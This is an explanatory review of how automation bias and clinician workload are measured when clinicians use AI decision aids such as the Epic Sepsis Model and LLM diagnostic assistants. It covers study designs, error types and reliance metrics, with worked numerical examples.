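# Automation bias and clinician workload in AI decision support: how they are measured and tested before deployment

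## AI decision aids in clinical work and how they are evaluated

An AI decision aid is software that uses a model learned from data to give a clinician an alert, a score, a mark on an image, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient. The clinician still makes the final decision, but AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a shift from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter" for the software's output.

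Measuring the accuracy of an AI decision aid does not show whether clinicians follow it when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias, or whether using and checking it reduces their work or adds to it. The answers depend partly on the kind of aid, when it gives advice and how it was tested.

### One patient and four kinds of aid

When a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient whose record lists an allergy to that family of drugs, a warning appears on the screen. This prescribing alert follows a prewritten rule, not a learned model, so strictly speaking it is not an AI decision aid. It is still the natural starting point. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists safe prescribing among the areas where computer advice has had the most impact.

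She stays in hospital, where the staff worry about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health record, runs in the background and produces a new sepsis score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold that the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the staff to consider treatment. Epic counted 731 US hospitals using the model's second version in August 2025, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

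Some months after recovering, she has a routine mammogram. Software marks a small patch of the image, and the radiologist looks at it again. Later, her kidneys begin to fail for no obvious reason. Her doctor pastes her history and test results into a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, which returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses with an argument for each.

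A mark on an image is easier to check than a diagnosis written in fluent prose. A radiologist can inspect the marked region in moments. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working it out independently.

### Fixed rules and learned models

A programmer can read the allergy rule, predict what it will do for any patient and rewrite it when the guidance changes. Developers don't write a learned model's rules directly. In supervised learning, the most common method for diagnostic aids, they give an algorithm many past cases labelled with the right answer. The algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the gap between its outputs and the labels as small as it can.

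Some models resemble a readable rule more than others. Version 1 of the Epic model was a regression with fixed coefficients, roughly a weighted sum of facts about the patient. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 is an ensemble of decision trees that combines age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' recorded assessments, drugs and procedures. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier trees. A hospital can also retrain version 2 on data from its own past patients, so two hospitals with the same product may be running somewhat different models.

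Challen and colleagues describe three safety problems with learned models. First, a model can make confident errors on inputs unlike its training data. For example, one system for reading eye scans worked well with images from one make of scanner and poorly with images from another. Second, such an error is hard to trace when no line of code corresponds to it. Third, if regulators withdraw a drug overnight, a hospital can edit a prescribing rule by hand, but a model trained on years of prescriptions has no data yet on what clinicians now prescribe instead.

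### Where the advice enters the work

Advice can reach a clinician before she forms a judgment, while she is forming it, or after she has committed to it. Triage software acts even earlier, sorting the patients or images that people will look at. Prescribing alerts and sepsis scores appear while the clinician is working. Marks on a mammogram can appear when the radiologist first opens the image or only after she has finished reading it, depending on how the hospital sets up the software.

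*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these positions directly. The study gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before answering, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. Graders scored diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps. Average scores were 85% for physicians who saw the analysis first, 82% for those who saw it second, and 75% for those with only conventional resources. The overall difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, but physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

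Asking for the clinician's answer first gives researchers a record of what she thought unaided, but it does not guarantee that the model's opinion will be independent of hers. In this trial, the physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The transcripts suggested that those answers influenced the model's analysis, although it was instructed to assess the case separately.

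When software triages cases, no person may ever review the ones it sets aside. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a version of this that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed for radiology. Software alone would handle the images on which its confidence is high, and radiologists would handle the rest, seeing the software's advice only when they were unsure.

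### Counting right and wrong answers

An aid that flags some patients and not others has four possible outcomes, two of them errors. A false positive is a flag on a patient without the condition, and a false negative is a patient with the condition whom the aid did not flag. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives real counts for version 2 of the Epic model. It covers 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston and treats a score of 25 or more as an alert. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the specificity it reports.

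| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 (true positives) | about 3,830 (false positives) | about 4,480 |
| No alert before onset | 399 (false negatives) | about 27,070 (true negatives) | about 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the aid flags, here 62% (650 of 1,049). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 87.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 14.5% (650 of about 4,480), so a nurse who responds to these alerts sees about six false ones for every true one.

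The predictive value is low mostly because sepsis was rare, occurring in 3.3% of stays. On a ward where one patient in five developed it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 56%. Predictive value also depends on the threshold, and the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four US health systems to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it ranged from 14 to 37, and the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%.

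Studies also differ in the unit they count. The table counts hospital stays, but the software issues a score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated predictions for each hour of the stay, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They used Epic's general version of the model and expect a version adjusted to local patients to do better. The hourly count is still closer to what ward staff experience.

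None of these percentages reflects how much harm a mistake does. Challen and colleagues note that dermatologists deliberately over-diagnose dangerous skin lesions, which lowers their measured accuracy but is sensible when the alternative is missing a melanoma.

### The stages of evaluation

Evaluators have no agreed names for the stages of evaluation, as Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (DECIDE-AI). But the order of the stages is fairly clear, and Vasey and colleagues compare it to the phases of drug testing.

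Developers first test the model's accuracy on its own by running it on stored records and comparing its outputs with what happened to the patients. A hospital can then run it on current patients in silent or shadow mode, with the output hidden from staff. The Boston counts come from a model running silently, so they describe the software's output before any clinician had reacted to it.

Simulated studies test how clinicians use an aid without putting patients at risk. The cases may be written, as in the trial of GPT-4, or acted, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Researchers control what the aid gets wrong and know the correct answer. Simulation is less realistic than clinical practice because a written case usually presents information already organised around one diagnosis.

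DECIDE-AI covers early live use, when an aid's advice affects real patients on a small scale. It treats clinicians as study subjects alongside patients, since a user's experience can change how well an aid works. It allows developers to modify the aid at this stage if they do so safely and report the changes. According to DECIDE-AI, human-factors testing before deployment (watching representative users do realistic tasks with the product) will miss some problems that appear only on the ward. The checklist omits clinicians' trust in the aid because there is no accepted way to measure it.

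Google Health's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows why AI decision aids are evaluated in clinics as well as on stored images. On stored images, it was about as accurate as specialists. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the UK's professional body for ergonomics (CIEHF), summarises the problems Google's researchers then saw in clinics in Thailand, almost none of which a test on stored images could have revealed. Lighting varied between clinics, and the system rejected many photographs that human readers could have assessed. Staff retook pictures several times, patients waited longer, and some got referrals they did not need. Queues built up when the internet connection slowed.

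A comparative trial tests whether care with the aid is better than care without it, usually by assigning patients or clinicians at random. The aid should stay the same throughout the trial, because changes the protocol didn't plan for make the result hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* summarises two further guidelines for these trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's plan, and CONSORT-AI covers its report, which should include how people interacted with the aid and an analysis of the errors.

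Monitoring then continues for as long as the aid stays in use. Wong and colleagues gathered their data after version 2 had begun triggering alerts at their sites, while version 1 ran silently for comparison. They also checked whether alerts came before clinicians had independently ordered antibiotics, a lactate test, or a culture of blood or another body fluid. When the model correctly flagged sepsis, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the site.

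Hospitals do not always wait for external validation before adopting a prediction model. Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before external researchers found that it distinguished poorly between patients with and without sepsis. Version 2 does better at every site that Wong and colleagues studied. But the researchers knew of no earlier external validation of version 2 across several health systems, and hundreds of hospitals were already relying on it by then.

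### Why the model's accuracy is not the pair's accuracy

A little arithmetic shows what the first stage of testing leaves out. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the aid is right. Let $r$ be the share of those cases in which the clinician also ends up right, and $s$ the share of the aid's wrong cases in which the clinician ends up right anyway. The accuracy of clinician and aid together is then

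$$ar + (1-a)s.$$

If an aid is right 90% of the time ($a = 0.9$), a clinician who accepts 95% of its correct advice and catches half of its errors ($r = 0.95$, $s = 0.5$) reaches 90.5% accuracy. A more sceptical colleague who accepts 75% of the correct advice and catches 60% of the errors ($r = 0.75$, $s = 0.6$) reaches 73.5%. Testing the model alone measures only $a$, not $r$ or $s$.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians on difficult written cases. Clinicians working alone had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. With suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, the figure rose to 57.5%, but GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Assisted clinicians fell short of GPT-5 mostly because they did not use its correct suggestions: of 178 responses that were initially wrong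 when the suggestion was right, clinicians corrected only 85. Of 69 responses that were right at first, one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

Radiologists have shown a similar reluctance to rely on AI advice. At the transplant symposium, Rajpurkar presented a study of 227 radiologists in which the model beat 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but giving the radiologists its output did not improve their performance on average. His team thought the radiologists gave the advice too little weight.

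The gap varies between studies. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between physicians using either workflow and the model alone, which scored 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that the variation may depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice. In randomised trials of image-based aids, where clinicians can check a mark at a glance, those with AI detected more cancers, while a trial of open-ended diagnosis with a language model found no measurable gain. The review presents this as a hypothesis, and the gains that Bentegeac and Everett measured on open-ended cases suggest that it cannot fully explain the variation. How the software presents its advice probably matters too.

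### From control rooms and cockpits to clinics

The opposite worry, that people will let a machine's errors through, is older than clinical AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant leaves its operators to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. People do both badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, and the skills needed to take over fade without use.

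In *Automation bias*, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested professional pilots in flight scenarios where they could miss what the automation missed or make errors by following it. In *Automation*, Skitka reported to NASA on a companion experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half the students had a monitoring aid that stayed silent on six of the events. They missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without the aid, even though both groups had accurate instruments throughout. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7.

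## What automation bias is

Mosier and colleagues attribute errors like the students' missed events to automation bias, the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A person takes the machine's signal, or the absence of one, as the answer instead of looking for evidence and weighing it, and so makes the same errors as the machine.

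### Omission errors and commission errors

An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 article on nursing, gives the example of a novice in a hospital who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". That reasoning would often fail with the sepsis model in the Boston hospitals, which raised no alert before onset in more than a third of sepsis cases. Triage software in radiology can cause the same error, even where people still read every scan. *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance from the NHS training body Health Education England, warns that staff under pressure may come to treat unflagged scans as low-risk.

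A commission error happens when someone acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

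The same software can cause both kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students in their last two years of training prescribed for nine simulated patients, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. In the simplest scenarios, compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3% and incorrect alerts increased them by 33.3%. The rate of commission errors, in which students accepted a false alert, was 65.8%.

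Researchers can measure how many omission errors an aid adds, because people also miss things without one. Commission errors have no such baseline because, as Skitka points out, they are only possible when there is an aid to follow. In her experiment, the aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not. This result does not show how many they would have followed if a person had given the same wrong instructions.

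### Why the errors happen

The simplest explanation is that people look at less information when they have an aid. In simulated prescribing, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the software was wrong than when they had no software, and those who spent less time looking made more errors of both kinds. Challen and colleagues describe clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for evidence to confirm it. This effect is reportedly strongest when the system rates a case as normal, which seems plausible because a normal result, unlike a mark on a scan, gives the radiologist no particular place to look and a reason to move on.

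Skitka wanted to know whether people miss evidence that contradicts the computer or see it and discount it. She asked 70 students to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whichever it was. Skitka concluded that the students in her flight simulator had probably failed to check the instruments, rather than checking and dismissing them.

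She repeated the exercise with a car and a nuclear power plant, this time with one source calling for action and the other for none. People tended to favour the source that called for action, sometimes even when it was less reliable. Clinical alerts usually call for action too, so some commission errors may come from a general preference for action, unrelated to automation.

People can also look at evidence without taking it in, which human-factors researchers call "looking but not seeing". Some participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made errors after opening enough information to see that the software was wrong. Skitka's scenarios could not have detected this, because she wrote the gauge readings into the question and tested whether students had understood them. Her result is evidence against a general preference for machines, but it does not rule out inattention to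 evidence already on the screen.

Another explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less when they feel that someone or something else is doing the job. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. They answered the questionnaire after the task, though, so some may have been explaining their performance to themselves.

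Skitka also tested whether a second person would help. She compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, and the pairs made as many errors. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems at the same time, so the experiment tested the effect of a busy colleague, not a dedicated checker. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference either. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. This suggests that the two kinds of error do not come from the same failure to look.

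It is unclear whether language models make any of this worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes a clinician less likely to work out an alternative. *Augmentation or erosion* calls a similar concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### How automation bias differs from related problems

Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. AHRQ defines it as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, and researchers usually mean a habit of checking less often than the system's reliability warrants. A ward team that stops confirming that laboratory results are reaching the sepsis software is complacent, even if the connection works and no patient's care is affected. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a language model the first time she uses one shows automation bias, but she has had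 no time to become complacent.

Some evidence supports distinguishing automation bias from complacency. Human-factors researchers had mostly linked automation bias to people doing several tasks at once, one of which was monitoring a machine. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the aid's output was hard to check. But not all researchers distinguish the two in the same way. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Under that definition, much of what Mosier and Skitka call omission error counts as complacency, so two studies can report different amounts of automation bias partly because they count different things.

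Anchoring means staying too close to the first piece of information one receives, whatever its source. A doctor who reads "migraine" in a referral letter and then plays down signs of a brain haemorrhage has anchored, even though no software was involved. The novice who waited for an alert had no first diagnosis to anchor on. Anchoring and automation bias overlap when software supplies the first diagnosis a doctor sees, so researchers cannot separate them in an experiment that always shows the software's answer first.

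Alert fatigue leads clinicians to ignore the software rather than rely on it. *Deciding with the machine* describes a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. She could still make omission errors if she felt reassured when no alert appeared.

Under-reliance covers any rejection of correct advice, not only rejection caused by alert fatigue. In the nephrology trial, many clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis after GPT-5 had suggested the right one, even though false alarms had not worn them down. Health Education England gives two reasons why clinicians reject correct advice. Those with "aversion bias" are sceptical of AI in general, despite good evidence that it works, while those with "rejection bias" dismiss a particular recommendation because it contradicts their intuition.

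Finally, loss of skill concerns what clinicians can do without the aid. When the detection software is switched off, a doctor who finds fewer polyps than she used to may have lost skill, but this is not automation bias because she has no automated cue to follow. A doctor who copies a wrong answer from the software may still have her skills. The two problems are linked because clinicians who have lost skill are worse at catching the aid's errors, which was part of Bainbridge's point about plant operators.

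### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

So far, following wrong advice has looked like a mistake. It isn't always one. Suppose that an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a clinician does so 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, one would expect:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 76 | 4 |
| Clinician wrong | 19 | 1 |

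They disagree in 23 cases, and the aid is right in 19 of them:

$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.04} \approx 83\%.$$

If a clinician is right in 80 of 100 cases on her own and the aid is right in 95, she does best by always deferring to it when she has no further evidence. She will then make all five of the aid's errors, four of which she would have avoided on her own. A study that tested her only on cases where the aid was wrong would show her accuracy falling from 80% to zero. She might be judged severely biased, although no other policy available to her would produce fewer errors overall.

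It is convenient to assume that the clinician's and the aid's errors are independent. The most obvious way this could fail is that both tend to get hard cases wrong. They would then disagree less often, and the aid would be right in an even larger share of the disagreements.

Some definitions of automation bias include the judgment that reliance is excessive. The systematic review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), for example, defines it as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". Applying this definition requires knowing the right amount of reliance, which is hard to work out.

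When the clinician and the aid disagree, the odds that the aid is right are 19 to 4, or 4.75 to 1. If wrongly following the aid and wrongly overruling it are equally harmful, she should overrule it only when she has a new finding that is more than 4.75 times as likely if the aid is wrong as if it is right. A clear laboratory result could easily be that strong, but a vague sense of unease probably isn't, unless her unease has been very reliable in the past.

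She should also consider how reliable the aid is for the current patient, which may differ a lot from its average reliability. If, on images from an unfamiliar make of scanner, the aid is right only 60% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, the aid will be right in only 27% of their disagreements, and she should usually trust her own judgment. If she knows about the scanner problem and defers anyway, she is relying on the aid too much. If nobody has told her about the problem, the fault lies with whoever was responsible for telling her.

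On this account, a clinician who follows an aid's error shows automation bias if she had evidence that should have changed her answer, or could have got it with reasonable effort, and would have used it if she had been working without the aid. The evidence requirement excludes sensible deference to the aid, and the comparison with unaided work excludes mistakes she would have made anyway.

Skitka's omission errors fit this account well. The gauges were accurate and on the same screen, and students without the aid missed almost none of the same events. The aided students also did no better than the others at keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, the job that needed the most continuous attention. This weakens the defence that they sensibly saved their attention for other work.

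Many other studies are harder to judge. Lyell and Coiera found that few reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Asking clinicians how sure they feel doesn't reliably reveal the bias either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even in cases where their answer had changed from correct to wrong.

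By this arithmetic, a clinician who is less accurate than the aid and has no evidence beyond what it has already used does best to approve everything. Her approval may matter for legal or ethical reasons, but it will not catch errors. She can act as AHRQ's "final filter" only if she knows, or has the means and time to find out, things that the aid does not take into account.

### Whether the bias is specific to automation

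Even when following an AI error counts as bias, the automation may not have caused it. In response to a trial by Qazi et al., Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (*NEJM AI*, 2026) object that what trials call automation bias resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source, including colleagues. A junior doctor who hears a confident wrong diagnosis from a senior one is also more likely to get the case wrong. The objection applies to any trial that compares wrong AI advice only with correct advice or with none. Such a trial can show that wrong advice does damage, but not that the damage is greater because the advice came from a machine.

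This objection is strong for commission errors, which have no natural baseline, but weaker for omission errors. When Skitka's aid failed to flag an event, it gave the students no wrong information, yet they missed far more of those events than students without an aid. Wrong information cannot explain that difference. The two groups differed in whether an aid was also monitoring for events.

But people also relax when a colleague is keeping watch. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes of light, and those working in groups made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. So omission errors show that automation bias involves more than being misinformed, but not that people trust machines in a way they would never trust each other.

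Even if clinicians treat software exactly as they treat colleagues, the software advises on far more of their decisions. Few doctors ask a colleague about every patient, but a sepsis model can score every patient on a ward, day and night. A blind spot in a widely sold model can also affect hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas a colleague's affects only the people who consult her. This is a good reason to measure how often clinicians adopt an aid's errors, whatever one calls the tendency, though it doesn't show that the tendency is peculiar to automation.

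Researchers can separate the two readings by giving clinicians identical wrong advice and telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues did this in *Do as AI say* (2021), with physicians who read chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, some of it deliberately wrong, but some was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate, whichever label it carried. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, which would be unexpected if they were especially inclined to trust machines.

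For explicit advice on a single case, the evidence favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The experiment did not cover omission errors, or the trust that might build up over months with a system that is nearly always right. To test omission errors the same way, researchers would have to tell some radiologists that a colleague had screened a set of scans and tell others that software had, then leave the same abnormal scans unflagged for both groups. The term "automation bias" would be accurate if the software group missed more of those scans, but misleading if both groups missed equally many, because that would suggest radiologists rely on any screener, human or software.

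## How automation bias is measured

An aid has misled a clinician if its advice was wrong, her final answer was also wrong, and she would have been right without it. Researchers who know the correct answer can check the first two conditions. The third is harder to establish because she can see a case for the first time only once, either with the aid or without it.

A hypothetical study shows how much depends on the way researchers fill that gap. One hundred clinicians each judge one scan as normal or abnormal. They then see an aid's answer and may change their own. The aid is wrong in 20 cases.

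| Aid's advice | First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, above the aid's own 80%. But six patients get a wrong answer that they would not have received without the aid.

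### What each study design can show

Participants in the invented study give a judgment before and after seeing advice. This is the usual design in research on reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, mostly outside medicine, and 20 of them used it. The advantage of this design is that researchers can see each change of mind.

The main weakness of recording a clinician's answer before showing the advice is that the clinician has to look at the evidence first. Automation bias is partly a failure to look, so the design may prevent some of the behaviour it is meant to measure. People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. A second look at a scan can be enough, and the risk grows when time passes between the two judgments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) left two weeks between pathologists'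 unaided and aided estimates. A control group that judges the cases twice without advice would show how many answers change anyway.

Comparing an aided group with an unaided group avoids forcing clinicians to answer before they see the advice. Suppose a new group sees the aid's advice from the start and gives the same final answers as in the table. On the 20 cases where the aid is wrong, the aided group gets 45% right and the unaided group 75%. On the other 80 cases, the aided group gets 94% right and the unaided group 69%. Wrong advice therefore lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, and correct advice raises it by 25.

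These are net effects. The same 30-point loss would appear whether wrong advice misled six clinicians and helped none, or misled eight and prompted two others to find the right answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they record each clinician's answer before showing the advice.

Some trials compare wrong advice with correct advice and have no unaided group. In the invented study, this comparison gives a gap of about 49 points (94% against 45%), which overstates the harm from wrong advice. Of those points, 25 are the benefit of correct advice. The other 24 understate the 30-point harm, because the cases with wrong advice were slightly easier for clinicians working alone. Giving both groups the same cases removes the difference in difficulty, but the gap still combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, so there would be a gap even if clinicians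 ignored all the wrong advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o. According to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial compared erroneous recommendations with error-free ones. Its registration, also titled *Trust or Verify?*, lists a treatment group and a control group of 25 doctors each. This design can show that the quality of the advice affects doctors' performance, but it would need a third group working unaided on the same cases to show that doctors perform worse with wrong advice than with none.

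Omission errors need a different test, using cases with an abnormality that the aid fails to mark. Suppose the aid's 20 errors are all abnormal scans that it left unmarked. Unaided clinicians find 15 of the abnormalities and aided clinicians find nine. The aided group misses 11, but five of those would have been missed anyway, so six are attributed to the aid. Participants must also know that the aid is running, because otherwise they can't take an unmarked scan as a sign that it is normal.

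The absence of a prompt can cause harm in more than one way. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study of people reading mammograms with computer prompts. Some became less vigilant and missed abnormalities that the computer had not detected. When mammograms were ambiguous, some took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination. A count of missed cancers would not distinguish between these two effects.

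Researchers must also decide how often the aid should be wrong. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion* describes, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. If the system had been wrong only 1% of the time, 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms each would have seen 13 or 14 errors in total, which would have given the researchers little to measure.

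*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites evidence that people are misled by automation's errors more often when the automation is highly accurate. A test that includes far more errors than clinicians will see at work may therefore understate how readily they follow a rare one.

To test whether the bias is specific to automation, researchers have to vary whether the advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human, as Gaube and colleagues did. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports a similar result outside medicine. In three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert. The third study used civil servants, who were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

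### Counting negative consultations

A negative consultation is a case in which a clinician's correct first judgment becomes wrong after she sees the aid's advice. There are six in the invented study. The rate could be any of these:

| Denominator | Calculation | Negative-consultation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 6/100 | 6% |
| Cases where the aid was wrong | 6/20 | 30% |
| Cases where the aid was wrong and the clinician was first right | 6/15 | 40% |

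All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A hospital that wants to know how many patients the aid's errors will reach needs the 6%. The 30% is the share of the aid's errors that become new errors by clinicians, and it matches the loss found by comparing aided and unaided groups. The 40% best shows how easily wrong advice can change a right answer, because it counts only clinicians who were right before they saw the advice.

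Dividing by all cases makes the rate depend heavily on how often the aid is wrong. If the aid were wrong in five cases out of 100 and clinicians behaved as before, the 6% would fall to 1.5%, while the 30% and 40% would stay the same. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all cases and found 38 negative consultations in 560 estimates, or about 7%. They noted that this fits the range of 6% to 11% in the earlier review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The similar rates would show that pathologists are as suggestible as other doctors only if the aids in the various studies were wrong about equally often.

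The 40% figure is imprecise because it is based on very few cases. With six switches in 15 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%. Even a study of 100 cases may provide little evidence about what clinicians do when the aid is wrong.

The count also depends on how researchers define a correct answer. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, and an estimate was correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a particular DNA test. A change from 24% to 26% could therefore be a negative consultation, but a change from 30% to 70% could not, because both estimates are above the minimum. This definition makes sense if the only decision is whether to run the test, but it hides some very large errors.

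### Measures of appropriate reliance

Negative consultations leave out the good that advice does. Researchers who study "appropriate reliance" want to know whether people follow an aid when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Several of their measures look alike but give very different results on the same data:

| Measure | What it counts | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid's, out of all cases | 86/100 = 86% |
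| Switch fraction | Changes to the aid's answer, out of initial disagreements | 26/40 = 65% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers, out of initial disagreements | 29/40 = 72.5% |
| Conventional over-reliance | Wrong final answers, out of cases with wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% |
| Conventional under-reliance | Wrong final answers, out of cases with correct advice | 5/80 = 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | Errors corrected, out of first answers that were wrong when the aid was right | 20/25 = 80% |
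| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, out of first answers that were right when the aid was wrong | 9/15 = 60% |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction, the switch fraction and accuracy after disagreement. Raees and Papangelis point out that the agreement and switch fractions don't account for whether the advice was correct. The conventional measure of over-reliance does, but it attributes too many errors to the aid. In five of the 11 cases it counts, the clinician had already made the same mistake.

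Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures to deal with this, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both exclude cases in which the person's first answer agreed with the advice, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In the invented study, this removes 60 of the 100 cases. Relative AI reliance is 80%, the share of cases in which clinicians switched to the correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is 60%, the share in which they kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice, or 100% minus the 40% negative-consultation rate.

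Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately is more informative than using one number, because a change in the aid can affect them differently. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model, and half of them also saw which words had influenced it. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% against 69%), though it should have fallen noticeably if the explanations had simply made people more trusting. The model was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. Overall accuracy in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people would do with the model in normal use.

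Schemmer and colleagues also define reliance as appropriate if the person with the aid does better than either would alone. The invented clinicians meet this standard, since their 84% with the aid beats both solo scores, 70% and 80%. A patient might still consider their reliance inappropriate, because they give up two in every five of their right answers when the aid contradicts them.

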